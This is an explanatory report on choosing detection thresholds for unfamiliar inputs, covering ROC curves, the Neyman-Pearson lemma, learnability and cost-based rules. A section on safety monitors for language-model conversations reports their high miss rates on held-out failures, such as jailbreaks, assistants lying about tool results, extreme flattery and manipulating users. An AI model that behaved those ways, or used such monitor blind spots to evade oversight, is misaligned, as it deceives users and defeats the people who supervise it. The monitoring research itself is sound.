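# How to set the threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs to an AI system

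## Unfamiliar inputs and the two ways a detector errs

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and the accuracy its developers measure holds for inputs resembling those examples. Once in use, the model also receives other kinds of input, such as a road sign from another country or a scan showing a disease that was absent from the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify such inputs before anyone relies on the model's answer. The "distribution" is the range of data that the training examples came from. Here, a familiar input is one of the kind that developers built and tested the model for, and an unfamiliar input is one from outside that range. The technical terms are in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD).

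A detector gives every input a score and flags those that score above a threshold. A low threshold flags many inputs that the model would have handled well, and a high one lets through unfamiliar inputs that the model may fail on.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label MRI scans of the brain as "cognitively normal" or "Alzheimer's disease". They then gave it scans of stroke patients and of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The classifier has no label for either condition and always divides 100% between the two labels it has. On the stroke scans, its percentages for "cognitively normal" were nearly identical to those on familiar scans, so a doctor who looked only at the percentage would have had no warning.

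The percentages come from a formula called the softmax. The network computes one raw number per class, and the softmax raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the raw numbers gives the leading class 73%, a gap of 3 gives it 95%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Training widens these gaps for the examples in the training set but doesn't limit the gap for an input that belongs to neither class.

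Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Confidence can even rise on unfamiliar inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier of surgical instruments. When it labelled an image "grasper", its mean probability for that label was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from a different kind of operation.

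### From input to fallback

A detector works alongside the model and gives each input a score. In this report, a higher score always means a more unfamiliar input. If the score exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the input and triggers the fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of simply acting on the model's answer. It might send the input to a person, ask the user a question, call another model or stop. Otherwise, the system acts on the model's answer as usual.

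The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability, so less confident predictions score higher. Another method takes the values the network computes just before its final layer and measures their distance from those of the nearest training examples. A third trains a network to rebuild its input and uses the error in the copy as the score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed basing a score on this misleading probability because, in their tests, it tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even where it was too high on both. A score only has to rank inputs, so it can work even though the number is not a reliable measure of certainty. In the brain scans, however, the ranking largely failed too.

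To count a detector's errors, we must first decide which inputs are familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a safety engineering review, bases this decision on the conditions for which developers specified the system. Its example is a system that detects traffic signs in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside the specification, while a rare European sign falls inside it, even though the model may never have learned that sign because so few training images contained it. Flagging the rare sign could prevent an accident, but the flag would still count as an error if judged strictly by the specification.

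### The four outcomes

Every input is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the detector either flags it or does not. The table illustrates this with invented counts for 1,000 scans that reach the Alzheimer's classifier, 20 of which show some other disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (980) | False alarm: 49 | Correct pass: 931 |
| Unfamiliar input (20) | Correct flag: 17 | Miss: 3 |

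The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it fails to flag, here 3 of 20, or 15%. Together, the two rates are the threshold's operating point. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements as one error rate at a stated level of the other, instead of requesting "a robust OOD detector".

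Neither rate depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. That quantity is the base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are unfamiliar, and here it is 2%. It matters a great deal to the person who receives the flags, because it helps to determine flag precision, the share of flagged inputs that are in fact unfamiliar. In the example the detector raises 66 flags and 17 of them are right, which makes the flag precision 26%. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

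flag precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Published tests often use a mix of inputs that no clinic would see. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that models in clinical use mostly receive familiar data, but in their brain-scan benchmark the comparison sets are on average more than three times as large as the familiar test set. At that ratio, the operating point in the table would give a flag precision of 98%.

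Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a related reason. The detector in the table is right on 948 of 1,000 scans (94.8%), but one that never flagged anything would be right on 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as their reason for not judging detectors by accuracy.

### How to read an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, which is one minus the miss rate.

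Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A threshold above every score flags nothing and sits in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right, because the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and catching more unfamiliar inputs means flagging more familiar ones. In the top right corner the detector flags everything. Random scores would trace the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect detector's curve would pass through the top left. The height of the curve at the highest false-alarm rate the fallback can handle is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector would catch. The threshold in the table is the point with a 5% false-alarm rate and 85% of unfamiliar inputs caught.

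AUROC, the area under this curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 50% is no better than chance. For the Alzheimer's classifier, the score based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of 63.3% on stroke scans and 49.3% on glioma scans, while the score based on distance to training examples had 96.3% and 96.7%.

The distance score responds to a change of scanner at least as strongly as to a stroke, which makes the last two figures harder to interpret. Gutbrod and colleagues held back all scans from one scanner model, taken of people with the same two diagnoses as in training, and the score separated these from the familiar scans with an AUROC of 97.6%. The stroke scans also came from other institutions, so some of the 96.3% may reflect differences between scanners rather than lesions. For a hospital that uses the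 held-back scanner model and has tested the classifier on it, each flag on those scans would be a false alarm.

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show which one to use, and it can hide large differences at the threshold in use. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs from another collection as the unfamiliar inputs. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 95.3%, but at a threshold that let 95% of familiar images through, it missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which slightly alters each image and rescales the network's raw numbers before the softmax, raised the AUROC by less than four points, to 99.1%, but reduced misses to 4.3% at the same 5% false-alarm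 rate.

Both 34.7% and 4.3% are values of FPR95, which here always means the miss rate when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Researchers disagree about which inputs count as positives, so "false positive rate" (FPR) can mean two different things. Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector wrongly accepts (a miss). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as positives, so a false positive is a familiar input that the detector wrongly flags (a false alarm). It also reports an "FPR95", but there the term means the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

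By coincidence the two papers contain almost the same number for the same score on classifiers of CIFAR-10 images:

| Published "false positive rate" | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 34.7% (Liang and colleagues) | 5% | 34.7% |
| 34.9% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 34.9% | 5% |

The table shows how much the definition matters, but it does not compare two detectors, because the networks and the unfamiliar images differed. Among the 1,000 scans in the earlier example, the first operating point would produce 49 false alarms and about 7 misses, and the second 342 false alarms and one miss. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the scores leaves its value unchanged.

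Even a stated definition of an error rate needs checking against the reported results. Gutbrod and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positives and define their metric as the false positive rate when 95% of familiar data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5%. But their results for individual sets of brain scans are all whole multiples of 1/181, and the test contains 181 familiar scans, so the results are most likely false-alarm rates at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar scans. If so, catching 95% of the stroke scans produces 27 false alarms among the 181 familiar scans with the distance score, and 155 with the highest class probability.

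Sometimes the published figures fit both meanings of "false positive". *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy and a 2% false-positive rate for a detector tested on 50 familiar MRI images and 50 unfamiliar images, including photographs and X-rays. The detector therefore made one error in 100 images. One error is 2% of either set of 50, so the figures would be the same whether the detector flagged a familiar image or failed to flag an unfamiliar one.

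From here on, every quoted figure appears as a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, whatever name its source gave it.

### A reviewer or an interruption

The right operating point depends on the fallback. When a reviewer backs up a high-impact decision, as with the brain scan, a flag sends the scan to a radiologist. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the radiologist's time, while a miss may leave a stroke or a tumour unnoticed. This is a reason to set a low threshold, as long as the reviewers have time to check all the flagged scans.

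*Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2022) describes a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that worked on routine hospital scans. After thresholding, it gave an answer on 5,873 of 20,857 scans (28.2%) and was right on 89.1% of those. The other 14,984 scans got no answer. Not all of these were false alarms, since the archive contained many old and poor scans. But a hospital that had bought such a system to save reading time would lose most of that saving.

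A phone app that names the breed of a dog in a photograph might respond to a flag by asking the user for another picture, with no reviewer to check the flag first. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, someone who photographs twenty dogs a week gets one unnecessary request a week on average, and may soon stop using the app. A miss gives the user the wrong breed, or a dog breed for a photo of a fox. If the mistake has few other consequences, the app can use a higher threshold than the hospital. How much higher depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often users submit unfamiliar photos.

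## Why lowering one error raises the other

The scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With an artificial detector, we can easily calculate how much one error rises as the other falls.

### A toy detector

Suppose that the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and those of unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. At threshold *t*:

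false-alarm rate f = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate m = Φ(t − 2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 familiar inputs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 1,587 | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 500 | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10 | 86% |

The hospital might choose a threshold near the top of the table, and the dog-breed app's developers might choose one near the bottom, where the detector catches only one unfamiliar input in seven.

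Removing a false alarm raises the miss rate more when few false alarms are left. Lowering the false alarm rate from 15.9% to 5% prevents 1,087 false alarms per 10,000 familiar inputs and adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% prevents only 90 and adds 23 points. The toy detector's AUROC of 92% barely reflects this.

### The best possible trade-off

Could a cleverer rule do better with the same information? Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson answered this in 1933, in a result now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let p_F(x) be the probability density of an input *x* among familiar inputs, and p_U(x) its density among unfamiliar ones. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio:

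L(x) = p_U(x) / p_F(x)

One rule flags *x* whenever L(x) > *k*, with *k* chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α, the highest acceptable rate. By the lemma, no other rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a lower miss rate.

Flagging a small group of similar inputs adds false alarms in proportion to p_F and catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to p_U. Under a fixed limit on false alarms, a detector catches the most unfamiliar inputs by first flagging the groups with the highest ratio of p_U to p_F. Swapping one of them for a group with a lower ratio would catch fewer unfamiliar inputs for the same number of false alarms.

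For the toy detector, the likelihood ratio at score *s* is e^(2s − 2), which rises with the score. A threshold on the score is therefore also a threshold on the ratio, so the table already gives the lowest miss rate possible with these scores at each false-alarm rate. The ratio at the threshold also shows how much the miss rate falls for a small rise in the false-alarm rate. It is 1 in the first row and about 14 in the third, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, lowering the threshold slightly reduces the miss rate by about 14 times as much as it raises the false-alarm rate.

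When the two distributions overlap, every threshold produces some errors. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least the area the two curves share, which is 31.7% for the toy detector.

### When nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs look like

Using the lemma requires both densities, but developers normally have only familiar examples. They can estimate p_F from these, but p_U depends on what turns up after deployment. If the toy detector's threshold stays at 1.64 and the unfamiliar scores have mean 1 instead of 2, the miss rate is 74%. If they have mean 4, it is below 1%. The false-alarm rate is 5% in every case, so nothing in the familiar data would reveal the difference. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) likewise argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that familiar data are enough to select a tolerable false-alarm rate, but that weighing it against the miss rate also requires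 unfamiliar data.

One workaround is to flag inputs with a low p_F. This matches the best rule only if p_U is the same everywhere, and it can fail badly. Bomatter and colleagues describe a widely replicated result in which generative models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. A detector using these likelihoods would flag the familiar kind of photograph before the house numbers. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some point out that in high dimensions the region of greatest density can contain almost none of the typical examples, while others attribute the result to errors in the models' estimates.

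### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training method can overcome this lack of unfamiliar examples. They applied the standard of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning to methods that use only familiar examples to choose a flagging rule. Detection is learnable if the method's expected error approaches the lowest error available as the number of examples grows, at a pace that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated family. In the simplest case, the error is the share of wrong decisions, (1 − b)f + bm, where *b* is the base rate.

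Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, overlap makes this impossible. The toy detector shows why, even when both of its bell curves are known exactly. At a threshold of 1, it is wrong on 15.9% of inputs, whatever the base rate. That is the lowest possible error rate if half of the inputs are unfamiliar, but if only 2% are, flagging nothing would be wrong on only 2%. No single threshold comes close to the best at every base rate, and the base rate can't be learned from familiar examples.

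Learnability is therefore a strict standard, and a detector that fails to meet it may still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the method knows the base rate in advance.

The problem remains even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for this case, which applies when the flagging rules have limited complexity, as those of ordinary neural networks generally do. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an unfamiliar input could fall into any of them. Accepting inputs in these gaps risks missing unfamiliar ones, but flagging them raises false alarms on familiar inputs absent from the training set.

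Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable if a family of rules simple enough for ordinary supervised learning contains an error-free rule. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this. They also showed that allowing rules of any complexity doesn't help, and that no method can guarantee an error below b(1 − b) for every non-overlapping pair. At a base rate of 2%, that limit is 1.96%, barely below the 2% error from never flagging anything. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so ranking inputs without choosing a threshold doesn't help either.

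The positive results all depend on restricting what the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be. Garov and Chaudhuri worked through several such restrictions:

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| No overlap | No |
| A gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions |
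| The same, and familiar inputs have a density, so they don't pile up on the region's edge | Yes |

In this table, "yes" means that some finite number of examples is enough, but that number may depend on the unknown distributions. A team can calculate a sufficient number in advance if it knows the gap or the degree of smoothness, and also knows a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread. In the convex case, knowing that limit is not enough to calculate the number in advance.

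If no unfamiliar input lies within a known distance τ of a familiar one, a detector can use τ as its threshold and flag every input farther than τ from its nearest training example. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false-alarm rate falls as more training examples fill the familiar region. In practice, however, τ is unknown.

Fang and colleagues find a gap plausible in the usual benchmarks that pair handwritten digits with photographs of objects, since the two differ in both content and style, so detection may be learnable there. They note that two collections of similar photographs with different labels may overlap, and they call the theory of such cases an open question. A brain scan showing a stroke shares most of its content with a healthy one, so it probably belongs with these harder cases.

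They also studied the case where developers need to consider only a finite number of familiar distributions. In that case, if inputs fall within a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule comes close to both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate for every unfamiliar distribution that might appear. If the available rules include one that flags nothing, and so has no false alarms, and one that flags everything, and so has no misses, both of those lowest rates are zero. The condition then holds only where a single rule can bring both rates close to zero, which means there is almost no trade-off between them.

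### A measured curve

Published tests often give one operating point or an AUROC. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured three operating points for monitors that flag unsafe conversations with a language model. Commercial monitors have been trained on so many kinds of unsafe behaviour that it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 conversations and held back seven kinds of failure for testing. These included jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), lies about whether a software tool had worked, extreme flattery and insecure computer code.

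Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They combined its output with a detector of unfamiliar conversations based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. The points are the values that the guard model computes in its final layer at the end of each conversation. With *h* for a new conversation's values, μ for the average over safe training conversations and Σ for their covariance matrix, the distance is:

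√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The combined score is the guard model's output plus a multiple of this distance. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that didn't make the monitor miss more of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so none of the seven held-out kinds influenced it. They then set thresholds that flagged 0.5%, 1% or 2% of 2,160 safe, familiar conversations. Averaged over the seven kinds of failure, the miss rates were:

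| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 66.3% | 61.2% | 55.9% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 64.0% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 65.1% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and so how unusual the text is. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor missed 65.1% of the failures at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 43.7% at 2%. The toy detector would miss 72% and 52% at the same rates, so its errors are realistic.

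The best monitor changes along the curve. Perplexity is slightly ahead at 0.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance is well ahead at 2%. The small lead at 0.5% may be chance, because only about 11 flagged conversations determine that threshold. The miss rate for the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance at 1% is 55.2% elsewhere in the paper, which is inconsistent with these figures and unexplained.

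Miss rates vary much more between kinds of failure than an average shows. At a 1% false alarm rate, the same monitor missed 12% of the conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user and 98% of those with insecure code. A detector therefore has a separate curve for each kind of unfamiliar input, and the average depends on which kinds the testers included.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

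Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the existing curve. The change takes effect immediately and needs no retraining, but to reduce the miss rate without causing more false alarms, a team has to change the curve itself.

A better score can lower one error without raising the other. For example, Liang and colleagues' adjustment to the highest class probability removed most of the misses at the same false-alarm rate. At 1% false alarms, Feng and colleagues' combined monitor missed 60.6% of failures when the values for the Mahalanobis distance came from the original language model, and 55.2% when they came from the fine-tuned guard model.

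A second signal helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If the toy detector averaged two equally good scores with independent errors, its miss rate at 1% false alarms would fall from 63% to 31%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would fall only to 61%. A result from Feng and colleagues fits this. They ran five guard models together and used the highest output. The outputs were highly correlated, and the combination missed slightly more failures than a single guard model did.

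Adding the Mahalanobis distance to one guard model lowered the miss rate at 1% false alarms by four to six percentage points, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. Allowing the guard model alone 2% false alarms would have lowered it by about five points. Enlarging the guard model from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters reduced the miss rate from 70.7% to 64.0%, but the larger model needs more compute, and the small model with both extra signals reached 63.3%. A larger model also doesn't always help. In another model family, the monitor with both extra signals did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion, perhaps because the training settings did not suit the largest model.

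More information about each input works the same way as a second signal. A dog-breed app could ask for another photograph and average the two scores. If the errors were independent, this would again lower the toy detector's miss rate to 31%. The real gain would be smaller, because two photographs of the same fox share whatever makes it look like a dog. Extra material can even weaken a signal. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity averaged over a whole conversation worked poorly when only a few words were unusual, as in lies about software tools.

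When a system has a narrower intended use, fewer of the inputs that the detector tends to flag count as familiar. Feng and colleagues translated harmless test conversations into Swahili, and the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. A service intended only for English can count these as correct flags and keep its false-alarm rate of 1%. If the service also covers Swahili and a tenth of its harmless conversations are in Swahili, the same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 10.7%.

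Narrowing the use means that every Swahili speaker gets the fallback. Adding training data was a less drastic solution here. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test conversations and caught as many failures as before. This change would lower the false-alarm rate in the two-language service to 1.7%.

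### Drawing the curve for a real detector

A team needs two collections of inputs that it did not use for training, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The familiar collection should cover everything the system is meant to handle, including every scanner model or language, in realistic proportions. The unfamiliar collection should contain several kinds of input that could plausibly arrive, labeled by kind so that the team can plot each separately.

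Both collections need to be prepared the same way. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment that compared CIFAR-10 photographs with higher-resolution pictures of celebrities. Enlarging the smaller images to match gave the detector an AUROC of 0.999, but shrinking the larger ones instead gave 0.502, no better than chance. The detector had apparently been responding to the blur from enlargement.

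The team then scores every input and sorts the familiar scores from highest to lowest. With 2,000 familiar inputs, a threshold between the 100th and 101st scores gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score at or below that threshold. The team repeats the count at other thresholds to draw the rest of the curve. If the fallback can handle only rare false alarms, plotting the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale makes the low rates easier to read.

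Low false-alarm rates take the most data to measure accurately. A false-alarm rate of 1% measured on 2,160 familiar inputs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points takes about 15,000 familiar inputs. A miss rate of 36% measured on 100 unfamiliar inputs of one kind has a margin of error of nine points.

Finally, the team checks the miss rate for each kind of unfamiliar input at the highest false-alarm rate its fallback can handle. It should compare detectors at that same rate, because the detector that misses the fewest unfamiliar inputs at one false-alarm rate may not do so at another. If the miss rate is still too high, no other threshold will meet both limits, and the team has to improve the detector, narrow the system's use or choose a fallback that can handle more flags.

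## Calculating a threshold from costs and base rates

The number of flags that a fallback can handle rules out some thresholds but usually leaves many to choose from. If a team can assign a cost to each of the four possible outcomes and estimate the base rate, it can calculate which threshold has the lowest average cost.

### Pricing the four outcomes

For each outcome, the team writes down what happens next, who bears the consequences and whether they are reversible. It then sets a price. For the hospital with the Alzheimer's classifier, an invented list might look like this:

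| Outcome | What happens next | Who bears it | Reversible? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scan, flagged | A radiologist reads a scan that the model could have handled | Hospital | Yes | e₁ = $20 |
| Unfamiliar scan, not flagged | A stroke patient gets the label "cognitively normal" | Patient | Often not | e₂ = $5,020 |
| Unfamiliar scan, flagged | A radiologist reads the scan and finds the stroke | Hospital | Yes | e₃ = $20 |
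| Familiar scan, not flagged | The hospital uses the model's label | Patient, if the label is wrong | Sometimes | r |

Here *r* is the model's expected loss on a familiar scan, the chance of a wrong label times its cost. The list assumes the radiologist never overlooks a stroke and has time to review every flag.

The cost of a reversible mistake is the cost of reversing it. If a doctor notices the stroke the next day, the miss causes a day's delay and another appointment; if nobody notices, it may cost far more. The $5,020 is an average over all misses, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. It also has to include costs the hospital doesn't bear. The hospital pays for reviews, but patients suffer most of the harm from misses, so a hospital that counted only its own expenses would set the threshold too high.

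The costs also need to be measured from the same baseline. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticises the cost table supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. The table sets the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1, for the lost profit, and the cost of lending to a bad one at 5, for the lost loan. Both correct decisions cost 0. But a rejection leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of rejection should have the same cost, and the profit should be counted as a gain from lending to a good customer.

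This mistake distorts the bank's accounts but not its decisions, because lending to a good customer is still worth 1 more than rejecting them. If the bank entered the profit in both places, however, it would accept applicants with up to twice the odds of default. The equivalent mistake with a detector is to count the radiologist's time as a cost of false alarms only. The radiologist also reads the flagged stroke scans, so the $20 belongs in both rows.

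### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the probability that an input is unfamiliar, given what the detector has measured. The two possible actions then have these expected costs:

flagging: (1 − p)e₁ + p e₃

not flagging: (1 − p)r + p e₂

Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p)(e₁ − r) < p(e₂ − e₃)

The left side is the expected waste from flagging a familiar input, and the right side is the expected saving from flagging an unfamiliar one. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(e₂ − e₃) gives the rule:

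flag when p / (1 − p) > (e₁ − r) / (e₂ − e₃)

The quantity on the left is the odds of unfamiliarity. A probability of 1%, for example, means odds of 1 to 99.

The division assumes that e₂ is greater than e₃, meaning that the fallback handles unfamiliar inputs better than the model does. Otherwise, flagging them is pointless. If *r* is greater than e₁, the right side is negative and the input needs a flag however familiar it is, because the model's likely mistakes cost more than a review.

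Bayes' theorem splits these odds into the odds before anyone has looked at the input and the likelihood ratio L(x):

p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × L(x)

The rule then becomes:

flag when L(x) > (1 − b) / b × (e₁ − r) / (e₂ − e₃)

This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with the cut-off *k* set by the costs and the base rate instead of by a limit on false alarms. The toy detector's likelihood ratio at score *s* is e^(2s − 2), so its threshold is 1 + ½ ln *k*.

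Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change the threshold, because only the ratio of the two differences matters. A team that can't agree on prices in dollars can therefore decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more unfamiliar input. At the hospital's prices, that number is 250.

The ratio can differ from one input to the next. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if the probability is above 4%. Similarly, a hospital could use a lower threshold for patients who would suffer most from a missed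 stroke.

### From Chow's rule to unfamiliar inputs

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the standard cost-based model to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under this model, the machine rejects a character when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of a rejection. If a wrong reading costs $10 and a rejection costs $1, the machine should reject every character that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

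Rejecting an input is the best choice only when its expected cost is lower than that of every answer the system could give. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example with two classes. Choosing class 1 costs 0 if it is right and 9 if it is wrong. Choosing class 2 gains 3 if it is right and costs 10 if it is wrong. Abstaining always costs 2. With these costs, abstaining has the lowest expected cost when the probability of class 1 is between 38% and 78%. The same comparison could include other fallbacks, such as asking the user, each with its own cost.

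Elkan's version covers any decision between two actions when the truth also has two possible states. With "flag" and "don't flag" as the actions, his formula gives the lowest probability of unfamiliarity that justifies a flag:

p* = (e₁ − r) / (e₁ − r + e₂ − e₃)

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, which a stroke scan doesn't. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, added unfamiliar inputs to Chow's model. They proved that the cheapest policy is to accept the model's answer when

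r(x) + (e₂ − e₃) × b / (1 − b) × L(x) < e₁

and to flag the input when the left side is greater than e₁. This is the rule derived above with its terms rearranged. If unfamiliar inputs never occur, *b* is zero and Chow's rule remains.

The theorem also implies that the best classifier for familiar inputs remains the best one to use with a flagging rule, so developers can train the classifier first and add the rule afterwards.

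### Two worked cases

The two invented cases below use the toy detector, a base rate of 1%, and *r* = 0, as if the model were always right on familiar inputs.

In case A, the hospital, a false alarm costs $20, and flagging an unfamiliar scan saves $5,000. The lowest likelihood ratio worth flagging is 99 × 20 / 5,000 = 0.396, so the threshold is 1 + ½ ln 0.396 = 0.54.

Case B is the dog-breed app. An unnecessary request for another photo costs $0.05 in annoyance, and flagging a photo of a fox saves $0.50. The lowest ratio worth flagging is 99 × 0.05 / 0.50 = 9.9, which gives a threshold of 2.15.

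| | Case A: hospital | Case B: app |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.54 | 2.15 |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 1.6% |
| Miss rate | 7% | 56% |
| Flag precision | 3% | 22% |
| Avoidable cost per 10,000 inputs | $94,400 | $36 |
| The same if the system flags everything | $198,000 | $495 |
| The same if the system flags nothing | $500,000 | $50 |

The avoidable cost is what the detector's errors add to the cost of a perfect detector. Per input, when *r* is zero, it is

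(1 − b) f e₁ + b m (e₂ − e₃)

The last two rows show what each organisation would do without a detector. The hospital would send every scan to a radiologist, and the detector spares them about 70% of the scans. The app would never ask for another photo, and the detector reduces its avoidable cost by only $14 per 10,000 photos. If running the detector costs more than that, the app is better off without it, even at the best threshold.

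### When an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

Prices and base rates are often guesses. This table recalculates the thresholds after changing one estimate at a time:

| Estimate | Case A: threshold | False alarms | Misses | Case B: threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.54 | 30% | 7% | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Base rate of 0.1% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 38% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
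| Base rate of 10% | −0.66 | 75% | 0.4% | 0.95 | 17% | 15% |
| False alarms ten times as costly | 1.69 | 4.6% | 38% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
| False alarms a tenth as costly | −0.61 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.99 | 16% | 16% |

Making a correct flag ten times as valuable has the same effect on the threshold as making a false alarm a tenth as costly. A tenfold change in either one moves the toy detector's threshold by ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. When the base rate is low, a tenfold change in it moves the threshold by almost the same amount, because the odds are then nearly proportional to the base rate.

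The cost of misjudging the base rate depends on whether the estimate is too low or too high. Suppose the true base rate is 1%. A hospital that believes it is 0.1% will choose a threshold of 1.69, and its avoidable cost per 10,000 scans will rise from $94,400 to about $199,000, slightly more than if it sent every scan to a radiologist. If the hospital believes the base rate is 10%, its avoidable cost will be about $150,000, well below the cost of reviewing every scan.

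For the app, overestimating the base rate is more expensive than underestimating it. If its developers believe the rate is 10%, the avoidable cost rises from $36 to $92 per 10,000 photos, compared with $50 for never flagging anything. If they believe it is 0.1%, the cost rises only to $45. The hospital should therefore lean towards a low threshold when the base rate is uncertain, and the app towards a high one.

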